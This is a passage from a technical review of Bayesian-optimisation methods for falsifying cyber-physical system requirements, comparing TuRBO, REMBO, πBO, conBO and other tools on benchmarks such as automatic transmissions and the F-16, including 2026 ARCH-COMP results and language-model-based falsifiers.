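The argument depends on a bound on the simulator's error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − λ, the real and simulated motions never differ by more than ε during a run, and that changing a motion by ε changes its robustness by at most Lε, where L is a constant. If the worst simulated robustness, h*, is at least Lε, the real system then meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − λ. For example, L is 1 when robustness is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the simulator is accurate to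 10 centimetres in 95% of runs and the worst simulated clearance is 30 centimetres, the real system would avoid the obstacles with probability at least 95%.

This works only if the search has found the minimum. If it stops at a clearance of 30 centimetres when another test condition would bring the Segway within 5, the guarantee is wrong. Akella and colleagues kept the settings of the Gaussian process fixed because the proof that the search converges to the minimum requires fixed settings. A falsifier doesn't need such a proof, because each counterexample it returns has been checked in the simulator.

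### How much the choice of rule matters

Ramezani and colleagues compared acquisition functions inside TuRBO, which fits its surrogate only in a region around the best input so far. They gave each search up to 1,000 simulations and repeated it 20 times. The falsification rates on four of the problems were:

| Problem | Numbers in the list | Thompson sampling | Lower confidence bound | Probability of improvement, τ = 0 | Probability of improvement, τ = −1 |
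|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 (chasing cars), fixed format | 40 | 45% | 95% | 0% | 60% |
| CC4, free format | 8 | 75% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 3 | 70% | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Synthetic function SS, hardest version | 2 | 35% | 55% | 0% | 30% |

SS is an artificial function designed to mislead searches that follow the slope. Plain Bayesian optimisation, which fits one surrogate to the whole input space, still found a violation in all 20 runs. With only 20 repetitions, the spread on the F-16 problem, from 14 successes to 17, could easily be luck, but the spread on CC4 in the fixed format, from 0 to 19, can't be. Choosing simulations by their probability of a violation, the rule that best matches the goal of falsification, never succeeded on that CC4 problem.

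The reason may be too little exploration, since lowering the target to −1 raised the rate to 60%. Maximising the probability of a violation is right if the surrogate is accurate and only one simulation remains. Earlier in a search, a simulation that is unlikely to fail can still be worth running because its result gives information about other inputs.

In the example, suppose the program simulates x = 0.8 and gets 0.1. The prediction at x = 0.5 falls from 0.600 to 0.285, but its standard deviation also falls, from 0.593 to 0.223, so the chance of a violation there drops from 16% to 10% even though the new result was lower than expected. None of the four rules involves planning several simulations ahead, so they account for such effects only roughly, by favouring uncertain inputs.

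The choice made little difference on many other requirements. For example, three of the transmission requirements in the fixed format had falsification rates of 95% or 100% under all four rules.

### The first uses in falsification

Researchers began to use Gaussian processes for falsification around 2016. Chen and colleagues needed falsification as one step in requirement mining, which means finding a requirement that a system satisfies. The engineer supplies a template with a blank, such as "speed stays below some limit". A program fills in the limit, a falsifier looks for a run that breaks it, and the program loosens the limit until the falsifier can't find one. The falsifier uses nearly all the simulations.

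Chen and colleagues changed the confidence-bound rule so that uncertainty counts for less where the prediction is less promising. In a search for low robustness, the exploration term keeps its full weight at the input with the lowest predicted robustness and falls to zero at the input with the highest. In the worked example with β = 2, this changes the scores to −0.24 at x = 0.5 and −0.36 at x = 0.8, so the program picks 0.8 instead of the 0.5 picked under the ordinary rule. The researchers tested their mining method on a mathematical test function and an automatic transmission, and report that it outperformed others, such as one using the Nelder-Mead search, by 30% to 40% on average.

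Akazaki (2016) studied conditional requirements, of the form "whenever condition C holds, property P must hold". In STL this becomes

always (not C or P).

A run in which C never holds satisfies the requirement automatically and provides no evidence about P. An ordinary search can use up many simulations on such runs. Akazaki's method therefore fits a Gaussian process to the robustness of "always not C", which is negative when C holds at any point in the run. The user sets a target for the share of runs in which C holds. Before each simulation, the program calculates the share of remaining runs in which C must hold to meet the target, and estimates the region of inputs where C is at least that likely to hold. It then applies the confidence-bound rule only within that region.

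The test case was an engine model with three input numbers. The condition C was that the controller is in its feed-forward mode, and P was that the error in the air-to-fuel ratio stays below 0.2. The ordinary rule triggered the mode in about 58% of runs. With a target of 80%, the new method triggered it in about 79%. The experiment therefore showed that the method could control how often C occurred. It could not show whether the method found violations faster, because the requirement had no counterexample.

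In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization* (2017), Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues presented what they describe as the first testing tool for cyber-physical systems to support Bayesian optimisation. To handle inputs with many parameters, the tool searched a random low-dimensional slice of the input space. Wang, Hutter and colleagues had introduced this technique in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013).

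Deshmukh and colleagues compared the tool with two established methods that use no surrogate, on several industrial case studies. CMA-ES draws a group of inputs from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. Simulated annealing moves from one input to the next and sometimes accepts a worse one, but does so less often as the search goes on.

Ramezani and colleagues summarise the 2017 results as showing that Bayesian optimisation is comparable with other methods such as CMA-ES. They also point out that the experiments used a different random embedding for each example, without clear advice on which to choose. The results therefore reflect both the Bayesian search and the choice of embedding, which a tester would have to guess for a new system.

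## Where the basic method breaks down and how variants repair it

The worked example had one input number, and its robustness changed smoothly with that number. Real benchmarks are harder for plain Bayesian optimisation, which uses one Gaussian process over the whole input space. The chasing cars benchmark has 40 input numbers in its fixed format, the transmission's gear jumps from one whole number to the next, and an industrial system can have many requirements and a simulator that takes hours. Each of these weakens the method in a different way.

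### Why the search goes to edges and corners

The surrogate is more uncertain about inputs that are farther from earlier runs. An input at the edge of the ranges can't have earlier runs on all sides, and *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason why uncertainty is often higher near the edges. An acquisition function that rewards uncertainty therefore sends simulations there.

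The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose every range runs from 0 to 1, the program has simulated only the centre, and the kernel is Gaussian with a length scale of 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. If one number is at its limit and the others stay at 0.5, the variance is 0.63, however long the list. At a corner, where every number is at a limit, the variance is 0.95 for a list of three numbers and 0.99995 for a list of ten.

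Simulating one corner barely improves predictions at the others. Even two corners that differ in a single number are a distance of 1 apart, so a run at one lowers the variance at the other by only 2%. A list of 40 numbers has about a trillion corners, far more than a budget of 1,000 simulations can cover. The program can therefore spend its early simulations on the boundary and leave most of the interior unexplored. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) attributes this to the combination of a rule that favours uncertain points and results that affect predictions only nearby.

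Searching near corners and edges can still help a falsifier. The full-throttle violation of AT1, for example, is at a corner. Ramezani and colleagues found that plain Bayesian optimisation falsified another transmission requirement, AT2, after 13 simulations on average with 40 numbers in the list. With a list of the same length, it never falsified the three requirements they number AT7 to AT9. In their tests, these requirements were not violated near corners or edges.

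Part of the trouble may come from the length scale. Two random points in the n-dimensional unit cube are typically about √(n/6) apart, which is 0.7 in three dimensions and 2.6 in 40. With a length scale of 0.5, the kernel value at that distance drops from 0.37 to about two in a million, so each run gives practically no information about any other. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) credits recent work with showing that length scales have to grow with the number of dimensions. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that the usual maximum-likelihood fit can give state-of-the-art results if it starts from suitable length scales. From a bad start, the likelihood can be so flat that the fit makes no progress. Neither paper is about falsification, but they suggest that plain Bayesian optimisation with better-fitted length scales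 might do better than the version Ramezani and colleagues tested.

### Random embeddings

The random embedding that Deshmukh and colleagues used, called REMBO, shortens the list. Before the search, the program draws a random table A with n rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than n. It then searches over only d numbers, z, and simulates

x = Az.

This works if only a few directions in the input space affect the robustness, because a random slice then has a good chance of crossing the part that matters.

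Suppose a system has three inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the program searches over a single number z, which it multiplies by A = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) to get the inputs. At z = 0.5, it simulates (0.25, −0.6, 0.15). At z = 2, the second value would be −2.4, so the program moves it to the limit, −1. Every z above about 3.4 produces the same test, the corner (1, −1, 1), because all three values are at their limits. Ramezani and colleagues point out that this makes REMBO test the boundary too much, as plain Bayesian optimisation already does in high dimensions.

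Two later methods change the embedding. HeSBO copies each search number, sometimes with its sign reversed, into several places in the full list, so no value leaves its range. ALEBO draws the slice differently and uses a kernel suited to it. With both methods, the tester still has to choose d, and whatever the choice, the search can't return a failure off the slice. For example, if the embedding ties two throttle values together, no test will raise one and lower the other.

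### Trust regions

TuRBO, which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), keeps the full list but searches only a part of the space at a time. That part, the trust region, is a box around the best input so far. With every range scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the settings in *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), one box works as follows:

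1. Simulate a batch of random lists and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Centre a box on the list with the lowest robustness. Its sides start at a base length of 0.8.
3. Use the acquisition function to pick the next list from inside the box, and simulate it.
4. If the result is a new best, move the box there. After three improvements in a row, double the side length, up to a maximum of 1.6. After a set number of runs in a row without improvement, halve it.
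5. If the side length falls below 0.5⁷, about 0.008, discard the box and its surrogate and start again from step 1. Otherwise, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

If the search never finds a better input inside a box, the box disappears after seven halvings. Uncertainty is still high at the edges of the box, but those edges are close to an input that has already done comparatively well.

The box is a severe restriction. With 40 numbers, a box of side 0.8 fills only 0.013% of the input space. If the box is centred, each number can range only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the box contains none of the space's corners.

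The original method runs several boxes at once, each with its own surrogate. It chooses what to simulate by Thompson sampling, drawing a random curve from each surrogate and taking the lowest point across all the curves (*Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods*, 2025). The boxes share no information, which *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) considers wasteful. It also reports that trust-region methods had not gained much from using several boxes. In November 2026, *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) still described combining trust regions with a globally consistent surrogate as an unsolved problem. Ramezani and colleagues used a single box.

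### Priors from the user

Engineers sometimes have a good idea of where a system will fail. πBO lets them supply it as a probability distribution π(x) over the inputs. At simulation j, the program picks the input with the highest value of

α(x) · π(x)^(β/j),

where α is an ordinary acquisition function and β expresses the user's confidence. As j grows, the exponent goes to zero and π(x)^(β/j) goes to 1, so a wrong prior gradually loses its effect.

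Ramezani and colleagues used a U-shaped prior, with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 across each range, because many benchmark failures lie at the limits. They deliberately favoured the limits, which plain Bayesian optimisation favours unintentionally in high dimensions.

The prior's influence fades more slowly when the list of numbers is longer. Suppose β is 10 and the prior is the product of a separate weight for each number. Before any fading, a corner has 4ⁿ times the weight of the centre for a list of n numbers. By the hundredth simulation, the ratio has fallen to 4 for ten numbers but is still 256 for 40. By the thousandth, it is 1.15 for ten numbers and 1.74 for 40. A wrong prior that does little harm with ten numbers can therefore mislead much of a 1,000-simulation search with 40.

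### Failures in the interior and failures in the corners

Ramezani and colleagues compared these variants with two methods that use no surrogate. Corner-random search alternates between random corners and uniformly random points. Line search draws random lines through the input space and looks for low robustness along them. In the version tested, the lines extended beyond the input ranges, which made corner values more likely. They ran each method 20 times on every requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per run.

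Ramezani and colleagues grouped the requirements by how well corner-random search did. They classed 11 as hard because it mostly failed on them, and it succeeded in every run on another 13. They published averages for the hard group, and the second column below shows averages calculated in the same way from their individual results.

| Method | Average falsification rate, 11 hard requirements | Average falsification rate, 13 others |
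|---|---|---|
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79.55% | 79% |
| Line search | 64.54% | 91% |
| πBO with U-shaped prior | 38.18% | 93% |
| Plain Bayesian optimisation | 15.90% | 97% |
| Corner-random search | 9% | 100% |

The 11 individual πBO rates average 40.45%, so the published average is slightly wrong. The 9% figure for corner-random also comes from the individual rates.

In the hard group, TuRBO was about five times as successful as plain Bayesian optimisation, which never succeeded on seven of the 11 requirements. Much of this gap comes from how the requirements were sorted, because one that fails at many corners would have been easy for corner-random search and so kept out of the hard group. In the other group, the five methods rank in exactly the reverse order.

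Averaged over all 24 requirements, TuRBO and line search both reach 79%, and plain Bayesian optimisation reaches 60%. These averages depend on which problems are included, and several of the 24 are the same requirement with a different setting. The comparison also leaves out requirements that every method falsified quickly and those that were hard for all of them.

Some of the reversals are large. On AT′8, a transmission requirement with ten numbers, plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded in all 20 runs after 47 simulations on average. TuRBO with the confidence bound succeeded in 30% of its runs and needed 679 simulations when it did. Corner-random search needed five. On NN2, which concerns a neural-network controller and has 12 numbers in the free format, plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 100% of runs and TuRBO in 10%. The failures on NN2 had at least some numbers at their limits,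 and Ramezani and colleagues report that TuRBO never tested such inputs.

The synthetic function SS shows how a box can move away from the failures. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and it fails only at and near the corner (1, 1). From most starting points, the robustness falls in the direction away from that corner, so the box moves that way and then shrinks around a place with no failures. As the failing area got smaller over three versions of the problem, TuRBO's falsification rate with the confidence bound fell from 95% to 65% and then 55%.

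πBO did well at corners, but when its prior was wrong, the result depended on the number of inputs. On AT7 to AT9 with 40 numbers, it succeeded once in 60 runs. On a requirement with ten numbers, AT′6, it succeeded in 90% of runs with one setting and 100% with another, although the failures were not at the edges. Ramezani and colleagues credit the fading of the prior. That can't be the whole explanation, because πBO with a fully faded prior is just plain Bayesian optimisation, which managed 0% and 15% on the same two problems. The two implementations probably differed in some other way.

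Each method has a region where it is unlikely to find failures. TuRBO can miss failures in corners, particularly when the slope leads elsewhere. Plain Bayesian optimisation misses interior failures when the list is long, as does πBO with a prior that favours corners, and REMBO misses anything off its slice. A tester usually doesn't know where the failures are, but checking the corners first takes few simulations. On each of the 13 requirements in the second group, corner-random search needed fewer than 180 simulations on average, so a tester with a budget of 1,000 could start with it and still have most of them left for TuRBO.

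### Flat robustness

All these methods assume that robustness varies from one input to the next, but with discrete signals it may not. For example, a run violates AT′7 only if it follows a whole schedule of gears: first gear for the first second, second gear from 2 to 4 seconds, third from 5 to 7 and from 8 to 10, and second again from 12 to 15.

The condition "the gear is 3" has no natural margin, so the score takes one of two constant values, say +1 when a run breaks the shift schedule and −1 when it doesn't. A car that shifts down a tenth of a second too late gets the same +1 as a car that never leaves first gear. Until the search finds a violation, every run scores −1.

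When every test has given the same result, a Gaussian process fitted to those results predicts that value everywhere, and only its uncertainty varies. The lower confidence bound and the probability of improvement then both choose the most uncertain input, which in many dimensions tends to be at an edge of the search space. Plain Bayesian optimisation never falsified AT′7 in 20 runs. TuRBO falsified it in nine of 20 with each of its two best acquisition functions, and corner-random search, which learns nothing from earlier tests, did so in six, a difference that could easily be luck. When TuRBO finds no improvement inside its box, it keeps shrinking the box and then restarts elsewhere, so on a flat function it amounts to random testing in clusters.

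A better score can help more than a better search if the tester knows something about the system's internals. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022) used hybrid distances in a falsifier called PySOAR-C. These distances require a model of the system's modes, such as gears, and of the conditions for switching between them, so the system is no longer a black box. A hybrid distance can account for how many mode changes separate a run from the mode of interest, and how close the run came to triggering the next change. A car that almost shifts into third gear then scores better than one that stays in first.

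### Margins in different units

Robustness can also hide information when every signal is continuous. *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021) gives the example of a system that must keep its speed below 20 miles per hour and its engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute.

The scale problem can arise when a requirement combines quantities with different scales. Suppose the speed must stay below 20 miles per hour and the engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and a run peaks at 12 miles per hour and 3,900 rpm. The margins are 8 and 100, and "and" takes the smaller, so the robustness is 8. The engine is within 2.5% of its limit while the speed is 40% below its own, yet the score reflects only the speed. A run with the same top speed and a peak of 2,000 rpm would also score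 8. At this top speed, the engine affects the score only when it comes within 8 rpm of its limit.

Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 for the speed and 0.025 for the engine, so the minimum is now the engine's value. But Mathesen and colleagues note that masking can persist even when all variables have the same scale, because the minimum keeps only one value. A run that brings two requirements close to violation gets the same score as a run that brings only one equally close.

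*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020), by Sato, Waga and Hasuo, offers another repair, which finds an input that satisfies several conditions at once without combining their robustness values. The method optimises the robustness of one condition and treats the others as constraints, whose robustness only has to be positive. Falsifying the conditional requirements that Akazaki studied is one such task, because they are violated only when the condition holds and the property fails in the same run.

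### One surrogate for each requirement

Engineers often want to test many requirements on the same system. Searching for a violation of each one separately would multiply the number of simulations, even though a single run provides the data to score them all. Engineers can instead join the requirements with "and" and search for a violation of any of them, but the joint robustness is the minimum of the individual values, so the lowest value masks changes in the others.

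Conjunctive Bayesian optimisation (conBO), whose journal version appeared in 2026, developed from a method by Mathesen and colleagues called minBO. The central idea is to model the requirements separately and combine them only when choosing the next run:

1. Simulate a starting batch of inputs and record the robustness of every requirement in each run.
2. Fit one Gaussian process per requirement, all to the same inputs.
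3. Find the lowest robustness so far across all requirements and runs, y*.
4. For each requirement i, find the input with the highest expected improvement on y*, using that requirement's own prediction μᵢ(x) and standard deviation σᵢ(x).
5. Simulate the input with the highest expected improvement overall, add its results to all the data sets, and return to step 2.

In a one-dimensional example with three components, the lowest point was at x = 0.72. After the same four runs, plain Bayesian optimisation would next have tried 0.4, while minBO would have tried 0.67.

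Mathesen and colleagues tested minBO on two models, running 50 searches per method on each model, with up to 300 simulations per search. On the F-16 ground-avoidance system, the three joint requirements concerned altitude, whether the autopilot eventually switched off, and whether the aircraft was stable when it did. minBO found a violation in all 50 searches, after an average of 16 simulations. Plain Bayesian optimisation found one in 38 searches, after an average of 24. On the transmission model, where all three requirements limited the car's speed while engine speed was low, minBO succeeded in 48 searches and the plain method in 49. minBO thus did better only on the F-16 model, where the margins had very different scales, though two models are little evidence for a general rule.

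minBO stops one requirement from masking another in the data, but units still affect its choices. Return to the speed and engine limits, with y* = 8. Suppose that at one input the surrogate predicts a speed margin of 5 with a standard deviation of 4, and at another an engine margin of 500 with a standard deviation of 400. Each input has an 11% chance of a violation. Yet the expected improvement is 3.5 for the first and 21 for the second, because one is in miles per hour and the other in revolutions per minute. minBO would choose the engine test, and could keep neglecting the speed limit for the same reason. Rescaling the margins first would prevent this.

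Fitting a separate surrogate for every requirement also takes time, which grows in proportion to the number of requirements. This time is negligible when a simulation takes an hour, but not when it takes a second. Khandait's thesis includes an intermediate large-scale method, LS-emiBO, designed to find violations with less computation.

*Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) splits a single requirement into parts and fits a Gaussian process to each part as well as to the whole. An engineer supplies a diagram of which events tend to cause which, and the program uses the separate predictions to estimate how likely each combination of true and false parts is. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) replaces the Gaussian processes with a neural network for each requirement that generates test inputs. A bandit algorithm,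 which shifts trials towards the options that have worked well, decides which generator supplies the next test.

Some searches test several requirements together and stop at the first violation. If one requirement is much easier to break than the rest, such a search will usually stop there and provide little evidence about the others. The engineer then has to remove that requirement, or repair the fault, and search again.

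### Cheap and expensive simulators

When even a few hundred simulations take too long, a tester may be able to run some of them on a simpler simulator. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) describes its method as the first to do this in falsification. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it matches the real system, and multi-fidelity search chooses both the next input and the simulator to run it on.

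The surrogate links the two simulators by the equation

ρ_high(x) = η · ρ_low(x) + gap(x),

where η is a constant that the program estimates and the gap is a second Gaussian process. If the two simulators have agreed closely so far, a cheap run says a lot about the expensive one. If they have disagreed, the uncertainty in the gap remains large however many cheap runs the program makes.

The program chooses the next run by entropy search. Entropy measures how uncertain the program is about which input gives the lowest robustness. For each input and simulator, the program calculates how much a run should reduce this entropy, then divides by the computation the run takes. Suppose run A takes 5 units of computation and should reduce the entropy by 0.4, while run B takes 1 unit and should reduce it by 0.1. Run A gives a reduction of 0.08 per unit and run B gives 0.10, so the program chooses run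 B.

Shahrooei and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with seven uncertain quantities such as the pole's mass and length. They made one low-fidelity simulator by adding noise to the cart's states, and another by rounding the states to two decimal places. Over 30 steps, multi-fidelity search reduced the number of high-fidelity runs by up to 20% with the noisy simulator and about 10% with the rounded one. If one low-fidelity run replaced each high-fidelity run avoided, total computation would fall by about 16% and 8%, respectively.

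Even these savings are partly hypothetical, because Shahrooei and colleagues chose the cost ratio of 5 to 1 themselves, and adding noise to a simulation doesn't make it faster. The pole problem was also easy, and random search did almost as well as the other methods in a test with 25 steps. The lowest robustness averaged −0.102 for multi-fidelity search, −0.099 for plain Bayesian optimisation and −0.098 for random search.

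In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) acknowledged that hand-picked costs can make the method perform worse, because these costs directly affect which simulator it chooses. They based the costs on measurements instead, added a third level of fidelity and included an autonomous-driving problem. They report that the method found counterexamples with less computation than Bayesian optimisation on the full simulator alone.

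A violation in the fast simulator may be an artefact of its simplifications, so the tester has to rerun it on the full one. A real failure that the fast simulator misses is harder to notice. Suppose its model of a car leaves out tyre slip, and the real failure is a skid on a wet bend. Fast runs on that bend satisfy the requirement by a wide margin. Unless the surrogate already accounts for the difference between the simulators there, each of these runs lowers the predicted chance of a violation, and the search uses the full simulator elsewhere.

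## How Bayesian optimisation compares with other search methods

Bayesian optimisation had a mixed record in the 2026 ARCH-COMP results, published in July. The Bayesian entry ConBO-LS is the large-scale version of conBO, which fits a separate surrogate to each requirement. On the transmission requirement AT6a, with inputs in the fixed format, ConBO-LS needed 305 simulations on average to find a failure, while random search needed only 157. On CCx, which requires all five chasing cars to keep their distance, ConBO-LS found a failure in all ten runs and random search in six. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner among the eight tools because none had a clear advantage over all the others.

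### How the rivals search

Random search and simulated annealing, which ATheNA uses, build no model. Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier results, but only as one score per input. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) contrasts this with tools that learn a surrogate for how the system's state changes from one moment to the next. These tools can get more out of each simulation. A 33-second run of the transmission model, recorded every 0.01 seconds, has about 3,300 time steps, which Bayesian optimisation reduces to one robustness value for each requirement.

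ARIsTEO learns the system's dynamics as a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. It needs one run of the real model to start. It then uses the formula in place of the simulator to search for an input that causes a violation, and tries that input on the real model. If the real model doesn't fail, ARIsTEO refits the formula and searches again.

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) presents FReaK, which also fits a linear model but first adds extra quantities to the state. Suppose x becomes 0.9x at every step and y becomes 0.5y + x². The x² term makes this system nonlinear, but x² itself becomes 0.81x² at every step, so if the program tracks x² as a third quantity, all three rules are linear. Few real systems can be made exactly linear this way, so the linear model is usually an approximation.

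Because the model is linear, FReaK can compute its reachable set, which contains every state the model can get to with the allowed inputs. A solver then picks the least robust trajectory in that set, and FReaK simulates the corresponding input on the real system. If the system doesn't violate the requirement, FReaK uses the new data to improve the model. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies the solver as the bottleneck, because its work can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables in the problem.

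*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, which uses a decision tree as its surrogate. The tree groups past inputs by simple conditions, such as "throttle above 80 in the first five seconds", and predicts a robustness for each group. FlexiFal then tries new inputs that meet the conditions of a group with negative predicted robustness. If there is no such group, it uses the one with predicted robustness closest to zero.

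FalCAuN allows only a few input values. For the transmission, the throttle is 0, 50 or 100 and the brake is 0 or 325, with a new choice every two seconds. FalCAuN uses the system's responses to learn an automaton, a finite diagram of states and the moves between them. A model checker then searches the diagram for a path that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN can reuse the diagram for other requirements.

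ForeSee handles requirements whose parts have margins in different units. It calculates the robustness of one part at a time and treats the others as true or false. A tree search selects the most promising part to target, and CMA-ES then lowers that part's robustness.

The two new methods of 2026 are CRLFal and GLLMPro. CRLFal uses a neural network to build the input during the simulation, choosing the next pedal positions based on the car's response so far. GLLMPro gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the scores of past tests, and prompts it for new lists of numbers.

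### The 2026 results in the fixed format

The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means that the team reported no result.

| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | FlexiFal | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | – | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| AT6a | 10 (157) | 10 (305) | 10 (108) | 10 (228) | 10 (34) | 10 (31) |
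| AT6b | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) | 10 (265) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| AFC27 | 0 | 10 (102) | 10 (2.5) | 10 (33) | – | 10 (1.3) |
| CC5 | 10 (37) | 10 (32) | 10 (52) | 10 (450) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |
| CCx | 6 (397) | 10 (244) | 10 (102) | 10 (1,100) | 10 (40) | – |

The ConBO-LS figures are from 2025, because its team submitted no new results and the benchmarks had not changed. Each run starts with 100 sampled points before it uses the surrogate to choose more. On 11 of its 24 requirements in this format, the average number of simulations was below 100, so the starting sample must account for most of those violations. CC5 is one of these requirements, so the ConBO-LS result on it is almost no evidence about Bayesian optimisation.

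The surrogate was most useful for failures that random search often missed. ConBO-LS had more successful runs than random search on six requirements: AT1, AFC27, CC4, CCx, one of the neural-network controller's requirements and the pacemaker's only requirement. AFC27 limits the error in an engine's air-to-fuel ratio after abrupt throttle changes. ConBO-LS needed 102 simulations on average for this requirement, so the 100 starting points generally found no violation and the surrogate then found one almost at once. This may be another case of Bayesian optimisation sampling the corners of the input space, because a corner input can switch the throttle abruptly between its lowest and highest values.

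On the AT6 requirements, ConBO-LS did worse than random search. To violate AT6a, the car must exceed a speed of 35 within four seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. With too little throttle the car doesn't reach that speed in time, and with too much the engine doesn't stay below 3,000, so the violations are probably not at a corner of the input space.

ConBO-LS also had a smaller budget. The other tools could use up to 1,500 simulations for each requirement, but ConBO-LS had 1,500 for each model. On the transmission, it searched for violations of all ten requirements together and dropped each requirement after finding a violation. Its 305 simulations for AT6a therefore include work on the other nine requirements.

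Correcting for this doesn't put ConBO-LS ahead of random search on the transmission. ConBO-LS broke an average of nine of the ten requirements within its 1,500 simulations. Random search also broke nine, all except AT1, in each of its ten runs. Random search had a separate budget for each requirement, but because it ignores the scores, a tester could check one set of 1,500 random simulations against all ten requirements and expect about the same result. In the free format, ConBO-LS broke an average of 7.5 requirements and random search 7.4.

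Part-X, another Bayesian method from the same team, did much better on AT1 than ConBO-LS, so the poor result of ConBO-LS does not show that Bayesian optimisation in general is poor at this requirement. Part-X divides the input space into regions and fits a Gaussian process to each. It worked on one requirement at a time, with up to 2,000 simulations for each. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.5 simulations on average, which is almost the same as CRLFal. On AT6a it needed 154, about as many as random search.

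Surprisingly, ATheNA did not falsify AT1 in any of its ten runs, even though its engineers' hint to keep the throttle high for 17 seconds and the brake low for 25 was close to the answer. Full throttle exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2, so several values have to be almost exactly right at the same time, and simulated annealing may rarely achieve this.

CRLFal has the strongest results of 2026 on the models it was tested on. With at most 100 simulations per run, it found violations of 15 of the 16 requirements in every run, and of the remaining one, CC4, in eight of ten runs. Its reported results cover only the transmission and the chasing cars, so it may do less well on other systems.

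With ten runs per requirement, moderate gaps between tools mean little. ForeSee, for example, averaged 57 simulations on AT6a in 2025 and 108 in 2026 with the same published settings. The results also leave out computing time, which Khandait and colleagues could not compare fairly because the teams used different machines. Whether a method takes a millisecond or a minute to choose each simulation therefore doesn't affect its results.

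### FReaK and the free format

FReaK's latest competition results are from 2025 because it did not take part in 2026. The next table shows the free format. The last column covers LLM-Falsifier, the language-model method that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026 and tested outside the competition, with at most 100 simulations per run.

| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
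|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT51 | 1 (923) | 0 | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| AT6a | 10 (74.4) | 10 (187.4) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (3.3) |
| NN (magnet controller) | 10 (38.6) | 10 (366.9) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| CC5 | 10 (28.5) | 10 (42.3) | 10 (48.2) | 10 (17.1) |
| CCx | 7 (338.1) | 10 (232.2) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) |
| SC (steam condenser) | not run | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

On AT6a, FReaK needed about a tenth as many simulations as random search and a twenty-fifth as many as ConBO-LS. FReaK was the best of the 2025 tools on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared. On the other, CC5, ARIsTEO was the best of these tools with 31.4 simulations, but random search did better.

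ConBO-LS and random search both succeeded in all ten runs on 11 of the free-format requirements, and random search needed fewer simulations on average on ten of them. Most of those gaps are small. The largest is on NN, where a neural network has to bring a levitating magnet to a set position. ConBO-LS averaged 367 simulations there, and random search averaged 39. The shared budget may explain part of this gap, since ConBO-LS was working on several NN requirements at once.

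Learning the dynamics probably explains much of FReaK's lead, but its choice of signals may have helped too. In the fixed format, where every team has the same signals, Khandait and colleagues report that FReaK needed an average of 24.6 simulations on AT6a, still far fewer than random search's 157. But on CC4, FReaK's average rose from 177 simulations in the free format to 1,350 in the fixed one. A linear model may need much more data when the input has 40 numbers, as it does in the fixed format, or may be less accurate when the pedal positions can change abruptly.

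### Language models that guess the answer

LLM-Falsifier prompts a language model for one list of numbers at a time. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests, each with its robustness, some output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. For AT1, that is the moment of highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

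With GPT-5 mini as its language model, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools, including two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs. A numerical search has no results to learn from at that stage, but a language model can use general knowledge, such as the fact that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. An open-source model, gpt-oss-20b, produced this reasoning for AT1 and proposed full throttle with no braking.

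Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues repeated the tests with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and removed information from the prompt to find out how much the names help. When the inputs were numbered instead of named and the prompt left out the requirement, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten runs, after 25.2 simulations on average. With the names and the requirement, it found one in every run, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

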